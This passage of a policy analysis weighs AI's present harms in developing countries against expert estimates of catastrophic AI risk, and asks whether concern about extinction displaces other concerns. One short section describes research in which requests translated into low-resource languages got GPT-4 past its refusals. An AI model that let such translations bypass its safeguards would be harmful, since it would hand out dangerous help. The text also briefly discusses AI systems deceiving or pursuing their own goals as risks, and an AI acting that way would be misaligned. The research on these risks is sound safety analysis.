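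Telangana's farmers had made little use of information from the government, which left plenty of room for improvement. A forecast would help less where farmers already have a good one, can't get credit for extra seed, or receive the message after planting. The UN panel describes projects in 12 countries that overcome part of this problem by sending households cash or food when a forecast predicts trouble. Families ate more varied meals and sold fewer of their possessions. AI improved the timing, but much of the benefit probably came from the aid itself.

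Fixing existing software sometimes helps more than introducing a new AI model. In Mali, improving the reliability of a mobile app for community health workers more than doubled their chances of completing the minimum number of home visits.

### Harms that someone has measured

Models are easier to misuse in languages with little training data. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated requests for harmful help into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused almost all the English versions, but for 79% of the requests, at least one translation produced a harmful answer. That figure is out of date because OpenAI has long since replaced the model. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that models still produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages, but gave no rate. An English speaker with a translation program can exploit the same weakness, so companies have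 a selfish reason to fix it, which is unusual among the harms in this section.

In Bangladesh, an algorithm that used mobile phone data to find poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods. Such errors leave out families that need the money or pay families that don't. This is stronger evidence than most complaints about automated welfare because it compares the AI with the system it would replace, but it covers only one programme in one country.

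Data workers, who label examples used to train AI models, often earn little. The World Bank reports that those in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour in 2023. It calls this barely above the minimum wage of about $1.20, though the top of the range is two thirds higher than the minimum. These figures are three years old, cover only one country, and don't show whether the workers had better or worse alternatives.

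The World Bank cites research showing that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technologies such as facial recognition after political unrest at home. The timing suggests that they buy these technologies to control protesters as well as to fight crime, but it doesn't show how much the technologies add to repression. The count of arrests in Uganda that Segun and colleagues describe comes from the police and doesn't show how many of the suspects were protesters.

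Poorer countries also have fewer people to correct false information. Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations in 2025, or one for every 23 million people, while Europe had one for every 5 million.

### Harms known mainly from cases

Medical mistranslation can kill, but its frequency is unknown. The error Orembo mentions, which confused antibiotics with insecticides, occurred in Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation also turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. These examples justify keeping an untested machine translator out of a Tigrinya-speaking ward. But a hospital would need to know whether such errors occur once in ten sentences or once in ten thousand to compare the machine with an interpreter who is available only one day a week.

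Four Kenyan data workers told *Time* magazine in 2023 that labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's safety filter had left them mentally scarred. The filter made a model safer for its users, who therefore gained from work that the labellers say harmed them. Their accounts are credible and the harm is serious, but four interviews are too few to show how common it is. Employers could reduce it without knowing the exact rate, by shortening shifts on the worst material and providing proper counselling.

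Orembo also argues from an example about credit, in which a scoring system that relies on formal records excludes a street trader who has none. But a bank clerk using the same records would have refused her too, and a system that considers her mobile payments might accept her. Whether AI widens or narrows access to credit therefore depends on the data it uses and on how lenders treated informal workers before. A regulator could measure the effect by asking lenders for their refusal rates before and after they adopt AI scoring.

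Individual disputes over data centres' water use are well documented. The Google project in Cerrillos that Lehuedé described would have used about 14.6 million litres a day. A Chilean environmental court partly reversed its permit in 2024, and Google dropped the water-cooled design. Uruguayans protested against another Google data centre in 2023, during a drought that left Montevideo with salty tap water. That data centre would have used 7.6 million litres a day, and Google changed its design to air cooling too.

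The World Bank classifies both Chile and Uruguay as high-income countries, although critics often cite these cases as harm to the Global South. Both also have working courts and a free press, which may be why the residents succeeded and why people elsewhere heard about it. Low-income countries have few large data centres, and so few disputes over them. Disputes could become more common in middle-income countries, because developing countries now attract about 40% of new foreign investment projects in data centres. A government that wants the investment may be reluctant to publish how much water a project will use.

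### Depending on foreign suppliers

Dependence is mostly a risk of future harm. A foreign company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or obey its own government's order to cut off a customer. The danger is greater where a single supplier dominates. The UN panel finds that several steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips and the manufacture of the most advanced ones, each have one company with at least 80% of the world market.

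Building a data centre at home reduces dependence on foreign companies less than governments sometimes hope. It keeps data in the country, but the chips still come from abroad, and the owner may be foreign too. Segun and colleagues describe Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres and worry that Chinese and American companies will control the infrastructure. Buying from both makes a country less dependent on either, although their systems may not work well together.

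The World Bank recommends open models that run on shared regional computers. A supplier cannot take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. In a dispute with a supplier, a country that can run last year's open model would lose some quality, but its clinics could keep working. However, users can also remove an open model's protections against misuse. Open models may also become a less useful safeguard, because the share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020.

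### Who comes out ahead

So far, AI's benefits have gone disproportionately to people and companies that were already doing well. This is true between countries, as the figures on use show, and often within them. In China, the firms that gained most were already highly productive and were in places with good digital infrastructure. The benefits of the Kenyan business adviser followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

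But there is also good evidence that AI has often helped less experienced workers most in customer support, professional writing and software development. The difference may be that these workers have an employer who chooses the tool and defines the task, so AI only has to help them do it, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide which problem to work on and whether the advice was any good. If this explanation is right, AI will reduce inequality more reliably when a competent organisation, such as a clinic or an agricultural service, uses it on people's behalf than when people use a chatbot on their own.

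There is strong evidence that low-income countries are falling behind in the use of AI, but little evidence that AI has made them poorer overall. Their low use limits both the gains and many of the harms. Some groups are clearly worse off, such as freelancers whose clients now use AI instead. Nobody can yet estimate the net effect for a whole country, because the evidence of gains comes from a few trials and the evidence of harms comes mostly from individual cases.

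It is harder to judge who gains and who is harmed because researchers study some places much more than others. The UN panel warns that most economic evidence comes from advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. *From predictions to practice*, a World Bank analysis of how AI use spreads among occupations, left out low-income countries because it had too few observations. Harms and benefits in those countries are both probably underreported, so the missing data don't support either side of the argument.

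### The cost of waiting

A policy that slows deployment can hurt the people it is meant to protect, and this harm is hard to see. When a regulator delays a good diagnostic tool, the patients who go without it rarely learn that they could have had it, so the regulator is likely to hear complaints only about the tools it approved.

Suppose an AI tool would help 2,000 patients a month and harm 500, and would be obsolete in five years. For simplicity, count each harm as cancelling one benefit. Launching the tool now would then give a net total of 90,000 benefits over 60 months. Suppose testing it in the local language would reduce the number harmed to 100 a month. A three-month test followed by 57 months of use would raise the net total to about 108,000. A two-year test would lower it to about 68,000, which is worse than not testing. Testing produces a better total than launching immediately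 if the test takes no more than a little over a year.

The numbers are invented, but the comparison depends mainly on how long the test takes and how much harm it prevents. It can prevent a lot. In Nigeria, a clinical decision tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical habits from rich countries. Patients would have lost little by waiting while someone corrected it. But if monsoon forecasts are delayed past planting time, farmers lose the use of them for a whole season.

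Requiring medical AI tools to pass a test in every language their users speak could push some patients towards less safe products. A company may decide that Tigrinya speakers, for example, are too few and too poor to justify the expense. They would then have no approved tool, but many could still ask a general chatbot, which nobody has tested for medicine in Tigrinya. About one in four chatbot conversations already concerns health or wellness. Public money for the tests would avoid this problem, and so would a shared testing body like the regional institute that Orembo proposes.

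Slowing or pausing the training of larger frontier models would leave Rori, the retinal screening and the monsoon forecasts in place, because they don't depend on larger models being trained. But newer models have often been better in languages other than English. Microsoft found that use of ChatGPT surged in South Korea after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. A pause might postpone similar progress in Hausa or Lao, although developers could achieve some of it by collecting more text and adapting existing models.

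Governments can sometimes test a tool while offering it. Randomised trials, such as the one in 40 Kenyan facilities, give some people access immediately and help show whether everyone else should have it. This works best for tools whose mistakes a nurse or teacher can notice and correct. A welfare algorithm that removes families from a list without telling them should face a stricter test before it is used, because families it wrongly excludes may never find out why their payments stopped.

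## Comparing present harms with possible catastrophes

Testing the critics' premise about size requires comparing harm that is already happening with events that may never happen. In the most ambitious attempt so far, specialists rated both on one scale, and the results seem to favour the critics.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

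For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody takes new measures against the risk and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights, democracy or the environment that the researchers judged comparable.

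On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody takes new measures. With pragmatic measures, only five stayed above 10%, two of which the critics raise.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures | Experts who chose it as one of their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
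| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 21.6% at most |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Inequality and unemployment | roughly 11 to 19% | 11% | 21.6% at most |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system that pursues its own goals. The 17% for environmental harm comes from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The article misreports which concern the experts chose most often, but the other catastrophe probabilities that appear in both the article and the study match. The range for inequality is an inference. Pragmatic measures lowered the most responsive risks by 8 to 10 percentage points, so inequality, which ended at 11%, probably started no higher than 19%. Neither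 environmental harm nor inequality was among the five most common top concerns, the fifth of which got 21.6%.

Experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 44%, but from environmental harm by only 29%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the measures may work better on the risks that fell most, that work on those risks may have already begun, or that risks with higher starting estimates had more room to fall. The weaker effect on environmental harm is surprising because engineers already know how to power a data centre from clean sources, while nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced model is safe. The experts may have doubted that anyone would pay for the clean power.

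### Why equal percentages do not mean equal risks

The figures for AI's environmental harm and its dangerous capabilities are both 12% once people take sensible precautions. This doesn't mean the two are equally serious, mainly because the catastrophic level is so broad.

The financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm is low, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. One expert complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, this would count as catastrophic even in a future where most people flourish. *Severity likelihood heatmap*, from MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, states that experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so lay-offs that killed nobody could get the same rating as a pandemic that killed a million people.

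Whether AI's climate damage passes the $100 billion threshold depends on how the question is read. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of CO2 at about $190. At that price, AI's present emissions would do $100 billion of damage in a little over two years, using the high estimate of 250 million tonnes a year. But nearly all of this damage will come after 2030. An expert who included it should have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, while one who counted only climate damage before 2030 should have put it close to zero, because AI causes well under 1% of emissions. The average of 17% may partly reflect a mixture of these readings.

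Some experts may also have rated the state of the environment instead of AI's contribution to it. One wrote that the risk "was already severe without AI". When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results online, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If not, he suggested, AI may just have become associated with risks it hasn't increased. The study didn't include the comparison needed to test this.

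The experts also rated only their own fields, and people often specialise in a problem because it worries them. Only 34 rated environmental harm and 66 rated inequality, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. This bias could inflate all three average ratings, though the one based on 34 opinions is less stable. The question about top concerns avoids the bias because everyone could choose from all 24 risks, and the critics' two concerns did less well there. However, only two of the experts who gave their region were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, so a more representative panel might have put inequality higher.

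Other species hardly figure in the results. The scale has a column for environmental damage, where the extinction of a species counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly include harm to animals, so an expert who thought AI would make factory farming crueller had nowhere to record this. They also acknowledge that the study probably undercounts such harm.

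The scale's top level is also too broad, covering everything from 1 million deaths to the extinction of about 8.2 billion people, more than 8,000 times as many. If environmental harm and dangerous capabilities each have a 12% chance of reaching that level, but only dangerous capabilities could plausibly kill everyone within a few years, then dangerous capabilities are a much larger risk. The published averages don't show how much of each 12% comes from outcomes near extinction.

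The 24 percentages also can't be meaningfully added together because, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could appear under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

The study is good evidence that specialists in AI's environmental and economic effects take very large harm seriously, but weak evidence about how the risks compare in size. It did not cover how easily people could reduce those risks.

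### A year of AI's emissions, in deaths

Expected values allow a rough comparison between present harms and possible catastrophes. An expected value is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths therefore counts the same as 10 certain deaths.

The economist Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimates that each additional 4,434 tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. This central estimate includes only deaths from heat and cold, so deaths from floods, famine or war would add to the total. It also assumes 4.1°C of warming by the end of the century, which now looks too pessimistic. If governments hold warming to about 2.4°C, the estimate becomes one death for roughly every 9,300 tonnes.

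Bressler's uncertainty range is wide. At the low end, extra CO2 would save lives because fewer people would die of cold, and at the high end it would kill three times as many people as in the central estimate. In 2023 Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt reviewed several lines of evidence and proposed a rule of thumb of one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon. That is about 3,700 tonnes of CO2, close to Bressler's central figure, although they offer the rule only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

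AI's present emissions are between 60 and 250 million tonnes a year. One year of these emissions will cause between 14,000 and 56,000 deaths by 2100 at 4,434 tonnes per death, or between 6,000 and 27,000 at 9,300 tonnes per death. These figures leave out any emissions that AI helps other industries avoid.

For the catastrophe, Saeri and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, estimated how likely AI was to kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% by 2030, and specialists put it at 0.35%. For human extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters estimated 0.38% and specialists 3%. The table spreads each probability evenly over the years the forecast covers.

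| Source of harm | Expected deaths from one year |
|---|---|
| AI's emissions, low estimate | 14,000 |
| AI's emissions, high estimate | 56,000 |
| AI kills 800 million people, superforecasters' probability to 2030 | 10,000 |
| AI kills 800 million people, specialists' probability to 2030 | 350,000 |
| AI causes extinction, superforecasters' probability to 2100 | 400,000 |
| AI causes extinction, specialists' probability to 2100 | 3.2 million |

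AI's emissions come out as more harmful than the superforecasters' near-term catastrophe, but far less harmful than any of the other three. The size premise therefore fails for climate on most of these forecasts, even without counting future generations. The result reverses for someone who puts the chance of AI causing extinction this century below about 1 in 7,500 with the low estimate of emissions, or below about 1 in 1,900 with the high estimate.

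The forecasts are too uncertain to justify their decimal places. No one can check a probability of extinction against past cases, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The forecasters also answered before ChatGPT existed, so they could not account for the progress of the past four years. Bressler's figure is better supported, by records of how many people die at different temperatures, but he too had to extrapolate to a hotter world than those records cover.

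The calculation covers only one of the critics' concerns. Nobody has a comparable figure for biodiversity loss or for deaths caused by AI's errors in medical translation and welfare, so the size premise is untested for these harms. Such deaths could outnumber those from AI's emissions, or there could be very few.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future lives. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI this century is 1 in 10,000, well below what either group of forecasters gave. Counting only people alive today, the expected toll is about 10,500 deaths a year, slightly less than the low estimate for emissions. Including 100 billion future people who would never be born raises the expected loss to about 139,000 lives a year, more than twice the high estimate for emissions. At today's birth rate, 100 billion people would be born in less than eight centuries, and some philosophers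 think humanity could last for millions of years.

People disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss to anyone. Someone who thinks it isn't can still regard extinction as terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but has no reason to also count the loss of a huge future population. The size of that population also matters much less if a catastrophe kills 800 million people and the rest recover.

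But anyone who ignores future people to avoid this conclusion also has to count less of the harm from emissions. Most of the deaths that Bressler predicts are decades away, and many of the victims haven't been born. If a death counts for 2% less with each year of delay, a death in 2080 counts for about a third as much as one today. Critics who appeal to the interests of future generations on climate can't consistently dismiss them on AI, though they can dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is.

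### Distrust of tiny probabilities

Many people, including Müller and Spielkamp, are reluctant to let a very unlikely event dominate a decision. One remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man hardly worries about that risk. But the result depends on how someone divides up the risk. The superforecasters' 0.01% over about eight years is exactly 1 in 10,000, so it would count, but the risk for a single year is 1 in 80,000 and would be ignored. Under the same rule, a driver could ignore the harm from a trip that emits 100 kg of CO2, because it causes only about 1/44,000 of an expected death. If millions of drivers did this, they would ignore deaths that are almost certain to happen.

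A better reason for distrust is that the evidence for the probability is poor, but this usually changes the answer less than people expect. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' 0.35% is equally likely to be right or a hundred times too high. The average of the two is about 0.18%, so the expected deaths fall by only half, to about 177,000 a year, and still exceed those from emissions. To reverse the comparison, they would need to be at least 85% sure of the lower figure. Some people are that sure, and they have a coherent case for putting AI's emissions ahead of a catastrophe before 2030, but saying that we can't know the probability isn't enough to make that case.

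### Harms that weaken one another's defences

Adding up expected deaths assumes that each harm does its damage separately. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Toby Ord, one of the best known, wrote that he understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh describes another kind, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, build up until they pass a critical threshold and society can no longer recover.

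The usual method of adding up separate harms could understate the toll when several failures happen together. Suppose a country could lose its courts, its trusted news sources or its payment system, and losing any one of them would kill 10,000 people. If it lost all three at once, the government might collapse and 10 million people might die. An analyst who studied each failure separately would report a possible toll of 30,000. Based on that figure, a programme that protected the courts would seem poor value, even though it might prevent the collapse.

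The argument has a serious gap, because nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close any society is to one. Societies have also survived several severe shocks at once, and a shock can prompt repairs that make the next one less dangerous. Without some estimate of how much a given harm raises the chance of collapse, almost any social problem could count as an accumulative risk, and a funder can't use the concept to choose between testing a welfare algorithm and protecting a power grid.

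The argument also supports some critics more than others. Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights, which are close to the harms that Orembo and the civil society coalitions describe. Carbon emissions and species loss are not among its central causes. The two types of risk can also reinforce each other, since a government that has lost its citizens' trust would respond badly to an AI-assisted pandemic. Someone worried about a decisive event therefore has a reason to care about some present harms too.

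### A threshold that fits a smaller economy

A fixed dollar threshold misses disasters in countries with small economies. Malawi's annual output is a little over $10 billion, so losing all of it would not reach the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues use. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold that scales with the size of the economy, and compare it with those that AI companies and American states use.

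| Who set the threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |
| Anthropic | thousands of deaths | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB-53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | at least 100 dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
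| Ireri and colleagues | thousands dead or gravely injured | 5% of a country's GDP |

For Malawi, 5% of GDP is a little over $500 million, which is below the financial thresholds of all the other institutions in the table. For the United States, it is around $1.5 trillion, so the proposal's threshold is much higher than the companies' own when the loss falls on a rich country. The threshold isn't especially easy for poorer countries to meet either, since the ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which cost about 2.4% of GDP, would not qualify.

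Ireri and colleagues add two conditions. Frontier AI must be a necessary magnifier of an existing danger, and the harm must come fast enough to overwhelm a society's usual ways of coping. They argue that the same failure does more damage where services depend on one another and have no backup. If an AI system brought down a country's only widely used payment network, shops and clinics might have no other way to pay suppliers, while customers in a richer country could switch to another bank. Testing the system in California would probably not reveal this danger.

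The condition about speed excludes much of what other critics care about, including emissions, gradual job losses and the slow damage Kasirzadeh describes. The proposal therefore supports looking for a wider range of sudden disasters more than shifting attention from catastrophic to everyday harm.

A threshold also can't replace a total of the harm done. Nigeria has about a thousand times as many people as São Tomé and Príncipe, but a loss of 5% of GDP would count as severe in either. This makes sense for deciding when a government should act, but an international funder who used it to rank disasters would give each person in the smaller country about a thousand times as much weight. Equity weights, which give a loss more weight when it falls on a poorer person, deal with this better because they apply to people instead of countries.

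### Climate's own worst case

Climate change could also cause a global catastrophe, so it is misleading to treat it only as a familiar, limited harm. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists have studied warming of 3°C or more too little, given the damage it might do. They were especially concerned about famine, extreme weather, war and infectious disease, which could make one another worse. Bressler's figure leaves nearly all of this out.

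To see how much the omission matters, suppose climate change has a 1% chance of killing 800 million people this century, which adds 8 million expected deaths. If AI causes 0.6% of emissions throughout, the high estimate of its present share, it accounts for 48,000 of those deaths, or about 600 for each year of emissions. Even if the chance were 10%, AI would account for around 6,000 a year, compared with as many as 56,000 deaths from heat. A tipping point, beyond which warming would speed up or become irreversible, doesn't necessarily change the result much. Any given tonne is very unlikely to be the one that crosses it, and the average already includes the small chance that it will.

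The worst case for the climate is therefore a strong reason to work on climate change, but it adds little to the case against AI's own emissions. It helps the critics who want donors to move money from AI to climate work, because that money could help cut emissions from any source, not just data centres. These critics would still have to compare it with the worst case for AI. Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals. Both figures are one philosopher's judgement, but climate scientists can model many of the ways warming might lead to disaster, so readers have more evidence to check the first figure against.

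### Who would die in a global catastrophe

Preventing an AI catastrophe would probably protect more people in poorer countries than in rich ones, although critics often set catastrophic risk against poorer countries' interests. More than 80% of the world's people live in developing economies, so if AI killed 800 million people at random, over 640 million of them would be in those countries. In a real catastrophe, their share of the deaths might well be even higher. In the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. If someone used AI to design a worse virus, countries with few hospital beds and no vaccine factories would probably suffer most.

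This is a good reply to anyone who counts only present harms as harms to the Global South. It is weaker against the claim that emissions are especially unfair to poorer countries, because heat deaths will also be concentrated in hot, poor places, possibly even more so. It does not cover other species, which might suffer greatly in some catastrophes and recover in others once there were fewer people.

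The reply also depends on what kind of catastrophe people have in mind. A cyberattack that cost American banks $100 billion would be catastrophic on the scale Saeri and colleagues used, but it might hardly affect a farmer in Niger. Money spent on preventing it would mostly protect people already well off. Preventing an engineered pandemic would protect the farmer too, although he might reasonably prefer a clinic that can treat malaria this year.

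Some work would reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Ireri and colleagues looked for Africa-specific ways that an AI system might pursue the wrong goals. They concluded that unfamiliar conditions in Africa would be more likely to expose faults that could appear anywhere than to create faults found only there. Testing a model in a Kenyan hospital might therefore protect its patients and also reveal a flaw that matters in every country using that model.

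## Whether concern about powerful AI displaces these problems

The critics' third premise, displacement, is a claim about what would have happened without concern about powerful AI. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about rogue AI and one about a drought. The AI stories displace drought coverage only if the editors would otherwise have run more of it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have to look for indirect signs, and which signs are relevant depends on how displacement is supposed to work.

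| What might be displaced | How it would happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who read about extinction worry less about other harms, or editors drop stories about them | Concern or coverage falls as extinction stories increase |
| Lawmakers' time | A legislature debates frontier models and never reaches a bill on data centres | Bills on other harms stall while frontier bills pass |
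| Grants | A funder moves money from present harms to capability risk | Grants to the affected groups fall, or the funder's records give this reason |
| Companies' duties | Executives talk about distant dangers so that officials put off rules on present ones | Lobbyists cite distant dangers when they oppose such rules |

### Public attention

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York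 Times* so that the texts differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

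| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in the earlier study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values measure how easily chance could produce such a result, and are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the first effect, an increase in concern, is statistically significant. Displacement would produce a drop like the one of 0.42, but that drop narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third study, which was larger.

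This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about biased algorithms. It is weaker evidence about the critics' concerns, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name are bias, misinformation and job losses, not environmental damage. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose. And the experiments tested only the public's attention, not budgets or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question. An online essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, uses the experiments to argue that people should generally presume that claims of distraction are false, which goes further than the experiments can support.

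Warnings about extinction may not draw much public attention away from these problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

Media counts also suggest that concern about existential risk is not what displaces environmental problems. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, while 7.24% covered existential risks and 1.86% covered environmental risks. Existential risks therefore got nearly four times as much coverage as environmental ones, but about 93% of the articles did not mention existential risk,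 and at most about 2% of those covered environmental harm. Most of the articles that left out environmental harm were therefore about other subjects, not existential risk. The percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted the articles and put about 15% of a test sample in a clearly wrong category.

Comparing countries doesn't show a clear trade-off either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, combined socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category. American outlets ranked second both for that category and for failures and dangers of AI systems themselves. Israeli outlets ranked last for socioeconomic and environmental risks and first for AI system failures and dangers, as we would expect if one concern displaced the other, but six countries are too few to establish a pattern.

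News stories about data centres and water tripled between 2021 and 2025, while warnings about superintelligence became common. Coverage might have grown even faster without those warnings, but they didn't stop it from growing.

### Lawmakers' time

American state legislatures now pass far more laws about data centres than about frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 28 data centre laws enacted by 1 July. Over the same months, only Illinois's legislature passed a full frontier safety bill, though Connecticut enacted protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) includes resolutions and covers a longer period. It counts 473 data centre bills, of which 47 had passed by the end of July. About 420 of the 473 tried to address or investigate problems that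 data centres cause.

Local governments have gone further. Most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). New York adopted a one-year moratorium, and *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes the industry's fear that other Democratic states will follow.

Lawmakers' total attention to AI has also grown. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy association IAPP, reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills than ever in 2026 and examined frontier models more closely. A new bill on frontier models therefore need not displace one on water use.

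The new state laws are evidence against displacement for data centres, but much weaker evidence against it for the climate as a whole. Many of them protect households from higher electricity bills, and making a data centre pay for its own gas plant does not cut that plant's emissions. The laws also provide little evidence about attention to wildlife or poorer countries.

Algorithmic discrimination looks more like a case of displacement, but federal pressure is a simpler explanation. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protections against such discrimination, including a major weakening of Colorado's 2024 law, while frontier regulation slowly advanced. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". His order exempted certain subjects, including child safety and data centre infrastructure, and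 states have since been active on both. His administration also opposed state frontier laws, so federal support can hardly explain their progress.

### Grants and staff

Grants to groups that work on present harms did not fall when human extinction from AI became a prominent topic in the spring of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose by about two thirds. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

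These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but foundations plan months ahead, so a decline could have come after the period the figures cover. The figures also leave out environmental groups. Displacement is more plausible among donors who compare all causes with one another, since someone who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may well stop paying for malaria nets. A researcher would need to follow individual donors over several years to measure this.

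The clearest signs of displacement come from institutions with a fixed staff or remit. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute in 2025, the institute announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though it had promised in 2023 to study bias. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) calls this backpedalling. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped environmental impacts. Both the institute and the report continued to cover capability risk. The companies that Lazar and Nelson criticised for cutting teams that worked on existing harms may be a third case, but a company can also cut a team because it finds the team's work inconvenient.

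### Companies and distant dangers

California's record in 2025 fits the critics' suspicion about companies. The state enacted a frontier safety law, but bills requiring data centres to report their electricity and water use failed. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, calls blocking those bills one of the technology companies' biggest lobbying wins, in a half-year when they spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in the state capital.

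A critic who claims displacement, though, would need to show that lobbyists used the threat of advanced AI to defeat the reporting rules. Companies have an obvious reason to oppose such rules whether or not anyone worries about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they also observe that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

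Some executives have used the opposite tactic. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta could benefit from this distraction argument because it was releasing models that a strict law on frontier AI might have restricted.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also cites an argument from critics in the Global South that rich countries' talk of existential risk draws more capital into the digital economy, at the expense of people who already suffer colonial injustices. This is possible, because saying that a technology might end the world can also make it sound powerful enough to be very profitable. But Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the alarm.

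### Competition as a rival explanation

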